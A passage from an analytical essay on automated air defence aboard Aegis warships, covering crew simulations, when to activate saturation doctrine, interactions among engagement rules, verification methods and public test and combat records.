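Poor coordination also wastes missiles. Hong compares interceptors spread evenly over the targets with interceptors assigned at random, as might roughly happen if several ships fired automatically without sharing their choices. With 21 interceptors against 10 targets and an 80% chance of a hit, the even spread misses 3.7% of the targets and the random assignment misses 17.4%. Hong also proves that the even spread is best when all the targets are alike and the defender fires everything at once. If the ships share their choices,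 a computer can spread the interceptors much faster than people talking by radio, an advantage of automation that is separate from the decision to fire.

### Calfee's simulation of an Aegis team

These models reduce the crew to a single number, the time per decision, whereas Calfee tried to simulate the individual people. His program represented 11 positions on an Aegis cruiser's air defence watch, from the radar controller to the force tactical action officer, who in the simulation directed the defence of a whole group of ships. Each simulated sailor had levels of skill, experience and fatigue, handled messages in order of priority, and could make mistakes. The senior officers also had a decision-making style, from cautious to aggressive.

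The simulated team identified aircraft by adding up points for the information it had about them. Flying very low counted for 100 points, for example, and approaching the ship for 50. The team needed a total of 600 points to call an aircraft hostile at the lowest alert level, 500 at the middle level and 450 at the highest.

Calfee ran the program 170 times, mostly changing one attribute at a time, and recorded how long the team took to detect and classify contacts and how many it got wrong. Some results were as he expected. The share of wrong classifications fell from 14.6% to 7.8% as the force tactical action officer's skill rose from basic to expert. The share rose from 7% to 14% as the officer went from rested to exhausted. An aggressive officer reached a first classification about a fifth sooner than a cautious one and made slightly fewer errors.

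Calfee also compared two mixed teams. Rested beginners led by an exhausted expert did better than exhausted experts led by a rested beginner. The team led by the beginner detected contacts sooner, but took about 25% longer to classify them and made more errors (19.8% against 14.6%). This might suggest that the person who combines the reports limits the team more than the people who supply them. However, this is only one comparison, and other results made little sense. Expert radar controllers made more errors than beginners, and the team did better in bad weather than in good.

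Nine air defence experts rated the realism of statements about the thesis's results on a scale of 1 to 7. They mostly agreed with the statements, but some of these came from an earlier set of runs. The experts gave an average of 5 to the statement that the team led by the rested beginner made fewer errors, which is the opposite of the final result. Their agreement is therefore weak support for the model.

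More importantly for saturation, the tests did not include an attack. Each run had 50 contacts, all neutral airliners, and the ship could not launch missiles. The program contained a version of Auto-Special, but these runs could not show whether it would have helped an overloaded team. Calfee presented the simulation as a guide to what the Navy should test with real people.

Newer models mostly concern the interceptors. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) deals with assigning weapons to targets when several units have to agree while exchanging few messages. The general form of this problem is NP-complete, so no known method is sure to find the best answer quickly in every large case. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) uses a large language model to assign ten interceptors to ten targets to protect three sites on a flat map. Both address which weapon should go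 to which target, but a captain deciding whether to activate saturation doctrine has to know whether the crew is about to fall behind.

### When to switch to saturation doctrine

That is hard to judge because a crew close to its limit may look much like one with plenty of spare capacity. In the queueing example, the ship engages almost every missile in time when they arrive eight seconds apart, but fails to engage about a quarter in time when they arrive five and a half seconds apart. The captain therefore needs to activate the package before missiles start getting through.

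Even a short delay reduces the number of missiles the crew can engage. If the crew can work at the faster pace of 20 seconds per engagement from the start, it completes four engagements. If the captain takes ten seconds to recognise the raid and activate the package, the crew completes three. If the crew first spends 50 seconds engaging one missile by hand, it has time for only one more. The crew also cannot tell from the first tracks over the horizon how many missiles are behind them, so two missiles may be the whole attack or the first two of twelve.

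Hughes allows for a late response by multiplying the defenders' capacity by a readiness factor between 0 and 1. In the earlier case, two fully ready ships stopped all 16 missiles. At a readiness of 0.75 they stop only 12, and the remaining four disable both ships, the same damage a fifth attacker would cause if both ships were fully ready.

Activating early carries a different risk, which builds up the longer the package stays active. Suppose, for illustration, that an active package has a 1 in 10,000 chance per hour of engaging something it shouldn't. Over two hours the risk is 0.02%, but over a 30-day patrol it is about 7%. The hourly risk would depend on traffic, and would be higher near a busy air route than in the open ocean.

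A simple rule puts the two costs together. Let *q* be the probability that the coming raid will exceed what the crew can handle without the package, *L* the extra loss if the package is not active in time, and *C* the expected harm from activating it when it wasn't needed. Activating is the better choice when

*q* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If *L* is ten times *C*, the captain should activate the package when the probability of saturation reaches about 9%. If airliners are nearby and *L* equals *C*, the figure is 50%. No captain would work this out during an attack, and none of the three quantities is known precisely. But the rule suggests that the right moment to activate depends as much on what other aircraft are nearby as on the size of the raid, and a crew could discuss that beforehand.

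Raising the alert can also change how the crew classifies a contact. In Calfee's simulation, a contact scores 500 points if it flies very low and very fast toward the ship from a hostile area, answers a warning badly and gives no encrypted IFF reply. The team classifies this same contact as suspect at the lowest alert level and as hostile at the middle level. If a captain raises the alert and activates the package at the same time, the team is therefore more likely to classify a contact as hostile just when it has less time to check.

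Two measures could make the choice less stark. Calfee describes other Aegis doctrine that does not fire weapons but can query contacts by IFF, identify likely airliners from their height, speed and course, and remove false tracks from the screen. Activating these statements first would reduce the crew's workload while people still decided each shot. The captain could also activate saturation doctrine early with the Fire Inhibit Switch at red, as Galluch did before his simulated attack, so that the only step left is to turn the key. Somebody would still have to decide when to turn it, perhaps with only two tracks on the screen.

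## What happens when many rules are active together

Once a captain activates a package, all its statements apply to every track at the same time, so a statement that worked alone may have a different effect because of the others. Because navies keep their statements secret, the evidence here is mostly logical analysis, and much of it comes from civilian software. Telephone engineers, firewall administrators and builders of expert systems (programs that reason from if-then rules) have all had to find out what happens when many separately written rules run together. Their work is a good guide to the kinds of fault a package could contain, but not to how often they occur on a ship.

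### A simple model of a package

Let *Cᵢ* be the "if" part of statement *i* and *aᵢ* the action in its "then" part, and let *x* stand for the properties of one track. If *S* is the set of active statements, the package generates these orders for the track:

*R*(*x*) = { *aᵢ* : *i* is in *S* and *x* meets *Cᵢ* }

If the set is empty, the system takes no automatic action. If it contains one order, the system carries it out. If two or more statements contribute orders, the statements overlap, and the system needs a way to choose between the orders or combine them. Many firewalls use the first matching rule in a list. The method Aegis uses is not public, so the examples below include their assumptions.

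The formula leaves out three things that matter at sea. An action can change a track's properties, all the actions draw on the same launchers, and *x* contains only sensor data about an object, and that data may be wrong.

### How statements interact

The mildest interaction is a duplicate response, in which two statements order the same thing for the same track. Suppose one statement covers sea-skimming tracks, another covers fast inbound tracks, and each orders two interceptors. The overlap does no harm if the system treats the two orders as one, but if it carries out both, a raid of eight missiles that match both statements uses 32 interceptors instead of 16.

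Other overlaps produce contradictory responses, as in the earlier example of an aircraft that matches both an Auto SM and an Auto-Special statement. *Feature Interaction* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2002), a review of research on telephone services, describes a civilian case. A customer has both call waiting and a feature that forwards calls when the line is busy. When a second call comes in, the exchange can either hold it or forward it, so one of the two features will not work.

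A fixed order of precedence removes the contradiction, but it can cause masking, in which one rule keeps another from ever taking effect. For example, a broad statement might make the system wait for a person before engaging any air track within 30 km, while a narrow one makes it automatically engage any very low, very fast air track within 20 km. Every track that meets the narrow condition also meets the broad one, so if the system uses the first match and the broad statement comes first, the narrow one never operates, and the ship waits for a person while a missile comes in. If the order is reversed, the narrow statement is a sensible exception to the broad one. *Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies* (Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues, 2005) treats the first arrangement as a critical error and the second as worth only a warning, because administrators often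 write exceptions on purpose.

Statements can leave gaps as well as overlap. If one statement covers tracks below 100 m and another covers tracks above 300 m, neither applies to a missile at 200 m. A firewall can block whatever its rules do not mention, which is usually safe. A ship has no equally safe default, because firing at everything unexpected would be reckless and ignoring it could be fatal. In non-saturation conditions the crew can deal with tracks that no statement covers, but in a saturation attack it may not have time.

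In a chain, one rule changes a property that another rule depends on. Zave's *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (AT&T, 1999) gives a telephone example. Carol has blocked calls from Alice. Alice calls Bob, whose phone forwards the call to Carol and replaces Alice's number with Bob's. Carol's phone rings because the forwarding feature changed the number before the blocking feature checked it. Chains can also form loops. If one naval rule changed a track from "unknown" to "suspect" because it gave no IFF response, and another changed it back because it followed an air route, the label could alternate for as long as both rules were active.

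Statements can also interfere with each other when they apply to different tracks, because they compete for launchers. Suppose a launcher releases one interceptor every three seconds. One statement calls for two interceptors against each of ten drones, which takes 60 seconds of launcher time. Ten seconds into this, a missile appears that will hit in 40 seconds, and a second statement calls for a shot at it. If the launcher fires in the order the requests arrived, that shot leaves 50 seconds later, after the impact, even though each statement would have worked alone. A scheduler that put the most urgent target first would prevent this, provided that it ranked the targets correctly.

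Finally, one sensor error can mislead every rule at once. Two independent checks that are each wrong once in 100 times are both wrong only once in 10,000. If both use the same faulty altitude, they fail together, and the second check adds no protection. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. Scharre illustrates it with the Fukushima nuclear plant, where an earthquake cut the main power supply and the tsunami that followed flooded 12 of the 13 backup generators. If a package contains six statements about low-flying tracks, a single wrong altitude could satisfy all six, so they are not six independent safeguards.

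Some interactions are useful, though Zave thinks this point is missing from most of the telephone literature. For example, a rule that labels likely airliners forms a useful chain with an engagement rule that excludes them. Software can therefore find an interaction, but someone who knows what the captain intended has to decide whether it is a fault.

### Two sound rules and a friendly aircraft

An invented example shows how a chain can pass a careful check. A crew writes an identification rule and an engagement rule:

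- If an unknown air track is inbound, within 60 km, off the published air routes and gives no IFF response, change its identity to hostile.
- If a hostile air track is inbound and within 25 km, engage it under Auto-Special.

The crew tests the identification rule in local traffic with no engagement statement active. Over a week it wrongly labels four light aircraft as hostile, and each time an operator notices and corrects the label within a minute. The crew accepts the rule because wrong labels are quick to correct, while a missed attacker could sink the ship. The crew then tests the engagement rule while operators assign the identities by hand. The rule engages every simulated missile and no real aircraft, so it also passes.

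Some weeks later the ship is under attack with both rules active. A friendly fighter returns from a patrol with a broken IFF set, flying at 250 m/s and off the air routes. At 60 km the first rule labels it hostile. At 25 km, 140 seconds later, the second rule fires at it. An operator who needs a minute per correction could fix two wrong labels in that time, so if the fighter is the sixth track waiting for attention, its label won't be corrected before the second rule fires.

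Calder and colleagues define this problem in general terms. Suppose feature *F*₁ satisfies requirement φ₁ when it runs alone, and feature *F*₂ alone satisfies φ₂. The features interact if their combination violates at least one of the two requirements. Here φ₁ is that a wrong label does no harm, and φ₂ is that the ship fires only at tracks that a person has judged hostile. Both requirements held during the tests only because of how the crew ran the tests. No one had written either assumption into the rules.

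The two rules do not overlap, since the first applies only to unknown tracks and the second only to hostile ones, and no track can meet both conditions at the same moment. An officer looking only for overlaps could therefore find nothing wrong. Galluch's crew might have caught the problem, because it also looked at the combined effects of its statements. To find the chain, the officer has to check whether any rule's action changes something in another rule's condition.

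Running both rules together with the Fire Inhibit Switch at red would reveal the fault only if a friendly aircraft flew home with its IFF off during the test. The crew could ask a pilot to do this. Repairing the fault is harder. The second rule could accept only labels set by a person, but the system would then have to wait for someone to set them during the raid. A minimum speed of 280 m/s would prevent the system from engaging the fighter, but also from engaging any slower missile. The crew could exempt a corridor for returning aircraft, but an enemy who discovered it could send missiles down it, and a damaged aircraft might not be able to reach it.

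### Counting the combinations

The more statements a crew has, the more interactions it has to consider. With *n* statements there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 triples and 2ⁿ ways to have each one on or off. Twelve statements give 66 pairs, 220 triples and 4,096 on-off combinations.

If each test took ten minutes, a crew could test the pairs in 11 hours and the triples in about 37. Testing all 4,096 combinations would take 28 days without a break. A thirteenth statement would add only 12 pairs but double the number of combinations.

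Calder and colleagues found the same growth in telephone services and concluded that neither manual inspection nor simple testing could in general keep up with it. A crew can reduce the number of combinations it has to test by keeping groups of statements separate. If six of the 12 statements concerned only aircraft and six only surface ships, and the groups shared nothing, the crew could test each group on its own, with 64 combinations in each. But the groups would probably share a radar picture and some operators, and perhaps a launcher, so the separation would be incomplete.

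### For and against a fixed package

The best argument for the single button is that a fixed package is one combination out of the 4,096. The crew can test it as a whole, repeat the test in each new region, and know that the same combination will be active in the fight.

An operator who switches statements on one at a time under stress may activate a combination that nobody has tested. If the operator has a 1% chance of missing or mistaking each of 12 statements, the chance of at least one error is about 11%. Leaving out one statement changes 11 of the 66 pairs, because each of the other statements then runs without it. This might not matter, but it could if the missing statement is the one that labels airliners. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* proposes measuring the share of combinations that a set of tests has covered, because nobody has shown that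 the software is correct for the rest. By that measure, a test with all 12 statements on covers a quarter of the possible settings for pairs (both on), and doesn't cover any setting in which one is on and the other off.

Even a fixed set of rules can meet more combinations of tracks than anyone can test. Suppose a track has eight properties and the rules divide each into four bands, such as very low, low, medium and high. There are then 65,536 kinds of track. At one a second, a computer could present every kind to the package of rules in about 18 hours. Presenting every possible pair would take about 68 years, and a raid may contain a dozen tracks. Testers will also fail to anticipate some conditions. Scharre describes eight F-22 fighters whose computers crashed in 2007 as they crossed the International Date Line. The line's location was well known, but testing had not revealed how the software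 would react to crossing it.

When a package is activated, any errors in it also take effect at once. A crew that activates statements one by one can watch the effect of each and withdraw any that causes a problem. If 12 statements become active together and the ship fires at the wrong track, the crew first has to work out which statement was responsible. Switching that statement off leaves a combination of 11 that may be untested.

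This last problem would take little testing to fix. Only 12 combinations leave out exactly one statement, so a crew could test those along with the full package, 13 combinations in all. It could also divide the statements into three smaller packages and test all eight ways of having them on or off. A fixed package seems to me easier to justify than choosing statements during an attack, because any set of rules can meet tracks it was not tested on, while an improvised mix is also an untested combination of rules. This reasoning gives less support to activating everything at once. A few tested packages, activated in stages when there is time, would keep most of the benefit and let the crew see some of the errors before the rest occur.

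### Ways of checking a package

Five methods could help a crew or its shore support find bad interactions. Public evidence that navies use them on doctrine is thin.

| Method | Evidence of use on ships' doctrine |
|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Galluch's crew examined overlaps, by a procedure that Scharre does not describe |
| Consistency checking | Applicable in principle, with examples from civilian software |
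| Combinatorial testing | Applicable in principle, with examples from civilian software |
| Simulation | Galluch's crew tested its package, but Scharre does not say how |
| Replay of recorded local traffic | Crews test against live traffic, and replay is applicable in principle |

Pairwise comparison checks, for every two rules, whether any track could meet both conditions. Al-Shaer and colleagues automated this check for firewall rules. On a slow computer of the time, their program needed at most about a quarter of a second to analyse 90 rules. They also asked 12 network administrators, including experts and beginners, to write rules for given security requirements. The administrators wrote on average 40 rules for a single firewall and 90 for a network of three. The program found anomalies amounting to about 8% of the experts' rules for the single firewall and 18% for the network, compared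 with 27% and 39% for beginners.

At the experts' lower rate, a package of 12 statements would contain about one anomaly. The analogy is rough because many of the anomalies were redundant rules, which do little harm in a firewall, and a ship's review board may check its work more carefully than a volunteer doing an exercise. Still, the result suggests that experienced people make such mistakes often enough to justify an automatic check.

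Comparing rules two at a time can miss faults that involve three. If one rule covers tracks from 0 to 10 km and another covers tracks from 10 to 20 km, together they can completely mask a third that covers 5 to 15 km, though neither does so alone. Comparing only the rules' conditions also misses competition for launchers and chains of rules, such as the one involving the friendly fighter.

Consistency checking treats the rules as a set of logical statements and can follow a chain from one rule to the next. Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, look for four anomalies in expert systems: redundancy, ambivalence (contradictory conclusions), circularity and deficiency (gaps). An anomaly strongly suggests an error but does not prove one. Rules without anomalies can still be wrong, since a package that fired at every helicopter within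 range could be consistent.

Calder and colleagues add that a formal check applies to a model of the system, so its value depends on how well the model matches the real one. The number of possible states also grows so quickly that few of the methods they reviewed could examine them all. They still thought formal models useful, because writing one forces people to state their assumptions. That would have helped with the friendly fighter, where the crew had assumed that a person would check each label. Telephone company engineers often used automatic methods to pick out the combinations to examine closely by hand. This might suit a review board, whose members have little time and can judge the captain's intentions better than a program can.

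Combinatorial testing runs the software itself, using tests chosen so that every small combination of conditions occurs at least once. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did much of the research. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two factors cause most software failures, and NIST (2016) knew of no failure that involved more than six.

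Seven tests are enough to run every pair of 12 statements in all four on-off settings. In the first test, every statement is off. In the other six, each statement is on four times, and no two statements are on in the same set of four tests. This is possible because there are 15 ways to choose four tests out of six. Any two statements are then on together at least twice, and each is on at least once without the other. Running every combination of all 12 statements would take 4,096 tests. Each of the seven tests would still need tracks that could bring out a fault.

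Testing only pairs can miss the friendly fighter fault, which occurs only when both rules are active and the track is inbound, within 25 km, off the air routes and silent on IFF. Counting each rule separately, that is six conditions. If each were true in half of the tests, independently of the others, only one test in 64 would reveal the fault. Testing all combinations of six conditions would find it, but would take many more runs. Testers also have to know the correct response for every run, or they cannot detect an error. Kuhn and Okun, in *Pseudo-Exhaustive Testing for Software*, used a model-checking program to generate the expected responses when they tested part of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Kuhn, Yaga and colleagues (2018) extended the approach to rule-based systems. The collision-avoidance system is the closest to a ship's doctrine because it also has to react to nearby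 aircraft within seconds.

Simulation and replay complement each other. A simulated raid can show statements competing for launchers and interceptors, which a comparison of their wording cannot, but it contains only the situations its designers thought of. Recorded local traffic contains real aircraft doing things nobody planned, and a crew could replay the same week of traffic after every rule change to see which responses had changed. But the pilots in a recording can't turn away when the package sends a warning, so some of the engagements in a replay would never happen in reality. Like the live test in theatre, a replay contains no attack, and it is unlikely to include a friendly aircraft coming home damaged.

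Scharre argues that it quickly becomes impossible to work out all the relationships between the rules and everything they might do in their environment. This seems too pessimistic about the rules, since a program can compare a few dozen in under a second, but the argument is much more convincing about the environment.

Telephone engineers also tried to resolve conflicts while a call was in progress. In one method, the network detects when two features try to handle the same event, tries the possible outcomes, and undoes the unwanted ones. Many of these systems simply ended the call when they found a conflict, which Calder and colleagues thought might be reasonable because a single call is so cheap. A combat system could detect conflicts in the same way, but it has no equally harmless fallback, because it cannot return a fired missile to the launcher and doing nothing may let an attacker through.

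### Normal accidents and high reliability

Scharre describes two schools of thought on whether a good organisation can keep any faults that checking misses from causing accidents. One, Charles Perrow's normal accident theory, holds that accidents are inevitable, though infrequent, in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways that users and even designers do not foresee. Tight coupling means that one failure immediately affects other parts, leaving people little time or freedom to step in.

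At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the failures that caused the initial accident happened within 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to discover that one valve was closed and two hours to discover that another was stuck open. Many alarms went off together, but the plant had a separate procedure for each. A package of rules can create both of Perrow's conditions. In the invented example, the operator who corrected wrong labels provided the slack between the two rules. Once the raid kept that operator busy, the rules were tightly coupled, and a fault that had been harmless for weeks could destroy an aircraft.

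The high-reliability school points to organisations with far fewer accidents than Perrow's theory would suggest. These organisations train their people intensively, worry constantly about failure and learn from near misses. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced a strict inspection programme, and by 2003 it had lost no submarine certified under that programme. Scharre thinks Aegis crews have achieved something similar. They write their own rules, supervise them closely and use the system every day. Hawley, who studied the Patriot accidents, told Scharre that this daily use gives Aegis crews honest feedback on their performance, which Patriot crews lacked.

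I find this persuasive about the crews but much less so about saturation doctrine. The feedback comes from operating the radar, identifying traffic and testing rules with the weapons disabled. Galluch sailed for months with no doctrine active, so a long record without accidents may include very few hours with a live package. If 80 ships each had one active for two hours a year, the total over 30 years would be 4,800 hours. Even with no accidents in that time, the true rate could be as high as about one accident per 1,600 hours, by the rule of thumb used earlier for tests without a false match.

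Scharre recognises part of this problem and limits his claim about Aegis to peacetime. He notes that organisations become reliable through long experience of their normal conditions, while war is abnormal and has an enemy in it. An enemy who finds that missiles get through at a certain height can keep using that height until somebody notices and changes the rule. Some of this reliability carries over into a raid, since the crew is still present and may have tested the package well. William Kennedy, who worked in nuclear safety after a career partly spent on submarines, told Scharre that automation could be more reliable than people in emergencies that designers had planned for, and that people were needed for the rest. A raid much like the ones the crew tested against is an emergency they have planned for, but nobody can be sure in the opening seconds that it will stay that way.

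The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons. He expected the high-reliability school to explain why none had detonated by accident, but he found so many close calls that he sided with Perrow. Part of his explanation was that the military had to be ready to launch at any time and also never launch by mistake, and could not fully achieve both. A warship's captain faces a smaller version of this conflict when approving the conditions of an engagement rule.

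### If a machine learns the rules

Machine learning could change how the system classifies tracks, where a package's statements come from, and which of them are active. *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain* (2023), by Johnson, Green and colleagues at the US Naval Postgraduate School, considers the first two. The team divided the work from detecting a target to assessing the result into 28 functions and scored eight methods for each. The scores depended on the kind of output needed, the training data available, the number of inputs and how much explanation the operator needed. For classifying and identifying tracks, the team preferred logistic regression, which calculates a probability from a weighted sum, and association methods, which look for if-then rules in data. Neural networks did not come first for any function. The scores were the team's own judgements,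 so they are better evidence of what naval engineers were considering than of what would work.

Logistic regression would replace the separate conditions of an identification rule with one formula:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *p* is the estimated probability that a track is hostile and *z* is the weighted sum. Suppose training produced a starting value of −6, plus 3 for no IFF response, 2 for an inbound course, 2 for being off the air routes and 1 for flying low. If the friendly fighter is also flying low, it has all four properties, which gives *z* = 2 and *p* = 0.88. With a threshold of 0.85, the system calls it hostile, just as the handwritten rule did. A reviewer could still find the problem, because there are only five numbers to read. A large neural network may have millions, and none of them alone corresponds to "no IFF response", so the crew could not check the classifier by comparing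 conditions and would have to rely on testing how often it is wrong.

Even a low error rate could be dangerous. If a classifier wrongly labels 1% of harmless aircraft as hostile and 200 come within range over a day, it will mislabel two on average. An operator could probably correct both labels, but an active Auto-Special statement might trigger an engagement first. Every engagement statement that used the label would also repeat the error, which makes this another common-mode failure. Retraining the classifier would change the meaning of "hostile" in all of those statements, so the crew would have to test the whole package again.

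Scharre also warns of deliberate deception. Researchers had made images that looked like noise to people but neural networks identified as familiar objects with more than 99% confidence. That work is now old and concerned pictures, so it applies to radar tracks only by analogy. But an enemy has an obvious reason to look for flight paths that a classifier gets wrong.

Learned if-then rules would be easier to check because a crew could compare and test them in the same way as its own rules. Johnson and colleagues also suggest using association methods to verify that an engagement complies with the rules of engagement. However, if a record of 10,000 tracks contains only three real missiles, anything those three happened to share, such as arriving at night from the north, may look like a perfect rule. The review board would have to recognise the coincidence.

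Software that chose which statements to activate during an attack could respond faster than a captain, but it might activate any of the 4,096 combinations, and the main argument for a fixed package would no longer apply. Restricting the software to a few tested packages would avoid this. A navy could also let a learned classifier move a track only from Auto-Special to Auto SM, so that it could add a requirement for human approval but never remove one. A false alarm would then take up the crew's time instead of causing the ship to shoot down an aircraft, although in a large enough raid the ship might not have that time.

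## What official tests and combat have shown

Analysis can identify ways a package might fail, but observing how the combat system responds to incoming targets requires real ships. The public evidence comes from the Pentagon's tests of Aegis, the fighting in the Red Sea since 2023, and the 2026 war with Iran. It is fairly good on radars, interceptors and crews, but includes almost nothing on the rules that crews write for themselves.

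### How the Navy simulates a raid

The Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force runs most of the tests at sea. DOT&E approves the plans, observes the tests, and reports each fiscal year (which ends in September) on how effective and reliable the system is and how well it withstands cyber attack. It publishes a short chapter on Aegis but keeps most of its findings on effectiveness in classified reports. The chapter's title hardly changes, so editions are easiest to identify by fiscal year.

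DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program* for fiscal 2023 lists typical tests. Crews fired missiles at stand-ins for anti-ship cruise missiles and shot at an unmanned aircraft. They also tracked crewed aircraft and simulated firing at them.

One common stand-in for a missile is the BQM-74E, a jet-powered target drone flown by remote control from shore. Navy Matters' *Chancellorsville Drone Strike Accident* (2019), an anonymous blog post that quotes at length from a Navy investigation, gives its weight as 455 pounds and its top speed as 515 knots at sea level. To simulate a raid, the range sends several targets toward the ship together. The crew shoots at them in a live firing but only follows them in a tracking exercise. In tracking exercises, the controllers turn the targets away before they reach the ship, so the exercise ends just as a real missile would be most dangerous.

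Such a raid is hard to stage as planned. In its fiscal 2018 report, DOT&E describes a live firing by the cruiser USS Mobile Bay in which the targets flew a pattern significantly different from the intended one. The ship shot down all of them, but the test did not meet its objectives. The Navy had also planned to send small boats, a cruise missile raid and a drone against the ship in one event, which would have come close to the bad day that Galluch described to Scharre. Problems at the range and with the ship's schedule reduced the event to a single drone.

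Success against single targets is a poor guide to success against raids. If a ship stops 95% of single missiles, and each missile in a raid of eight is as easy to stop as a single one, the chance of stopping all eight is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. But the later missiles are probably harder to stop, because the crew and launchers are already busy. The fiscal 2018 report found that performance against single subsonic and high-diving supersonic targets was consistent with earlier results. Two years later, DOT&E was still waiting for more tests before it could make a final assessment of new software for closely spaced raids.

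### The unfinished tests of 2008

DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program* for fiscal 2009 covers a version of Aegis that the Navy tested between February and August 2008. The testers could not complete several key tests, two of them because a power modulator failed in the Phalanx, the ship's close-in gun. This part fails so rarely that ships do not normally carry a spare. Without the gun, the testers could not check the logic it uses for air and surface targets, or check for what DOT&E calls fratricide between the gun and the missile launcher.

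DOT&E does not explain the danger, but presumably the gun could hit an interceptor that has just left the launcher. This would be a physical form of interaction between rules. A saturation package would make it more likely because it could fire both weapons within seconds.

The other two gaps were in the radar's tracking of surface targets and the ship's defence against fast boats. Inadequate crew training contributed to both, and a misaligned optical sight on the gun also affected the boat tests.

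The Navy may have completed the fratricide test later. By fiscal 2014, DOT&E no longer listed the unfinished tests among its open recommendations. However, DOT&E gives no result for the fratricide test in its public chapters for fiscal 2014, 2018, 2020 or 2022 to 2025.

### The drone that struck USS Chancellorsville

On 16 November 2013 a BQM-74 drone hit the cruiser USS Chancellorsville off Point Mugu, California, during developmental testing, when engineers are still working on a new version. USNI News (2014) published the Navy's investigation report, dated 28 March 2014, and NBC 7 San Diego's *Human Error Contributed to Drone Crash Into Navy Ship* summarises its findings.

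The control team on shore launched the drone straight at the ship and then ordered it to turn away, but the control system did not carry out the order. The system had malfunctioned several times that day, and the team had gone ahead with the launch without telling the ship's crew about the malfunctions. On board, the weapons system recommended firing at the drone, but the crew ignored the recommendation. The drone punched a three-foot hole in the ship and started a fire, and two sailors suffered minor burns. Repairs took about six months and cost $30 million.

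According to passages that Navy Matters quotes, the official in charge of the test announced a "Rogue Drone" 17 seconds after the impact. At top speed, the drone would have covered about 4.5 km in that time. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, wrote that almost everyone involved had thought a collision extremely unlikely and had concentrated on collecting data.

The crew also had some reason to doubt its screens. In earlier exercises, after a drone turned away, the system would "coast" its track, extending the old course so that the drone still appeared to be inbound. The crew was therefore used to seeing tracks head for the ship, and until then those tracks had been harmless.

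In the accident, the computer recommended the right action and people overruled it. This is only weak evidence for automatic fire, because one correct recommendation doesn't show how often the system is wrong. The same computer had shown earlier drones as inbound when they were already flying away. An Auto-Special statement that engaged inbound tracks might have fired at some of those too, depending on how Aegis treats a coasting track, which is not public.

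Repairs after the strike delayed the start of the cruiser's operational tests from the summer of 2014 to early 2015, according to DOT&E's fiscal 2014 report. The drone did this damage without a warhead, which illustrates why range safety rules limit what the Navy can fly at a ship with people aboard.

### The simulation that the test office keeps asking for

A computer model could simulate raids that are too dangerous or expensive to fly. Its results count only if the Navy accredits it, which means formally accepting that it is good enough for a stated purpose. Accreditation normally requires comparing the model's predictions with live test results.

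The tests are meant to assess whether a ship meets a requirement called the Probability of Raid Annihilation, the chance that it stops every missile in a raid. Live firing alone could hardly establish this. If the required chance were 90% (an illustrative figure), the Navy would need 29 raids in a row in which nothing got through to show with 95% confidence that a ship met it, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. With eight targets in each raid, that would take 232 targets.

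DOT&E found in fiscal 2014 that nobody could assess the requirement for the new version of Aegis. The Navy had no adequate simulation, and it had no Aegis-equipped self-defence test ship, a vessel that can face incoming targets without a crew aboard. The two gaps were connected, because without close-in results from such a ship the Navy could not accredit a simulation either. DOT&E has returned to the simulation repeatedly since, and the expected date has kept moving:

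| Fiscal year of the report | What the Navy expected |
|---|---|
| 2014 | A test bed available by 2020 |
| 2018 | A test bed available by 2020, with limited use in operational tests in 2022 |
| 2020 | An assessment of the raid requirement on the newest destroyers in 2023–24 |
| 2023 | Accreditation for all mission areas no earlier than 2027 |
| 2024 and 2025 | Accreditation for assessing Baseline 10 in 2028 |

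The expected date for a trusted simulation has slipped by roughly eight years over an eleven-year period, though the table makes the delay look more precise than it is because the milestones differ slightly. The simulation will also be incomplete when it arrives. DOT&E explained in fiscal 2023 that the test bed, as configured for the upgraded Baseline 9 ships then under test, could not assess self-defence from beginning to end.

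The delay matters for saturation doctrine because raids large enough to need a package are the hardest for the Navy to reproduce with drones. Crews can run raids in their own training simulators, as Galluch's did, but a simulator good enough for practice may still give a wrong estimate of how many missiles get through.

### Reliability and software stability

DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program* for fiscal 2025 reports continuing concerns about the hardware reliability and software stability of the Aegis Display System, which shows tracks to the crew, and the SPY-1 radar, which most Aegis ships rely on. One software version, Capability Package 22-1, was "not currently operationally suitable" because it broke down too often and was not available enough of the time. DOT&E keeps the details and its judgement of the version's effectiveness in a classified report.

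DOT&E had already raised concerns about the reliability of the displays and the radar in fiscal 2022, and has done so every year since. In August 2023, radar trouble prevented the Navy from finishing a test event on the destroyer USS Preble. When the first ship with Baseline 10 took part in a missile defence test in March 2024, DOT&E found that problems with Aegis and the ship's newer radar had kept the Navy from collecting much of the data it wanted. A year later, exercises in which the cruiser USS Chosin shared tracks with another ship revealed performance problems in both Aegis and the network connecting the ships.

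A ship with an unsuitable system can still fight. DOT&E approved a plan to test the cyber defences of Capability Package 22-1 aboard the destroyer USS Frank E. Petersen Jr., which later fought in the war with Iran. *After 40 days of combat, Navy destroyer returns home* (Hlad, 2026) reports that the ship fended off scores of Iranian missiles and drones. If the ship still had Capability Package 22-1, poor reliability did not stop it from defending itself, perhaps because its sailors worked hard to keep everything running. A sailor responsible for Aegis on another destroyer, USS Laboon, told the defence publication Janes that the system was difficult to maintain in the Red Sea.

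For a crew with an active package, a display failure could be worse than a radar failure. A radar failure leaves the system with fewer tracks to engage, but if a screen freezes while Auto-Special is active, the system may keep engaging while the person who is supposed to stop a mistake cannot see it. That person could still turn the key in the Fire Inhibit Switch back to red, but without knowing whether the ship was about to shoot at a missile or an airliner. DOT&E does not publish how the displays fail, so it is unclear how likely this is.

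### Tests of the software and tests of a crew's rules

All these tests concern software and equipment that many ships share, not the rules that a particular crew writes. Software that works correctly will still apply a badly chosen speed threshold, and a software crash can cause even a well-written package to fail.

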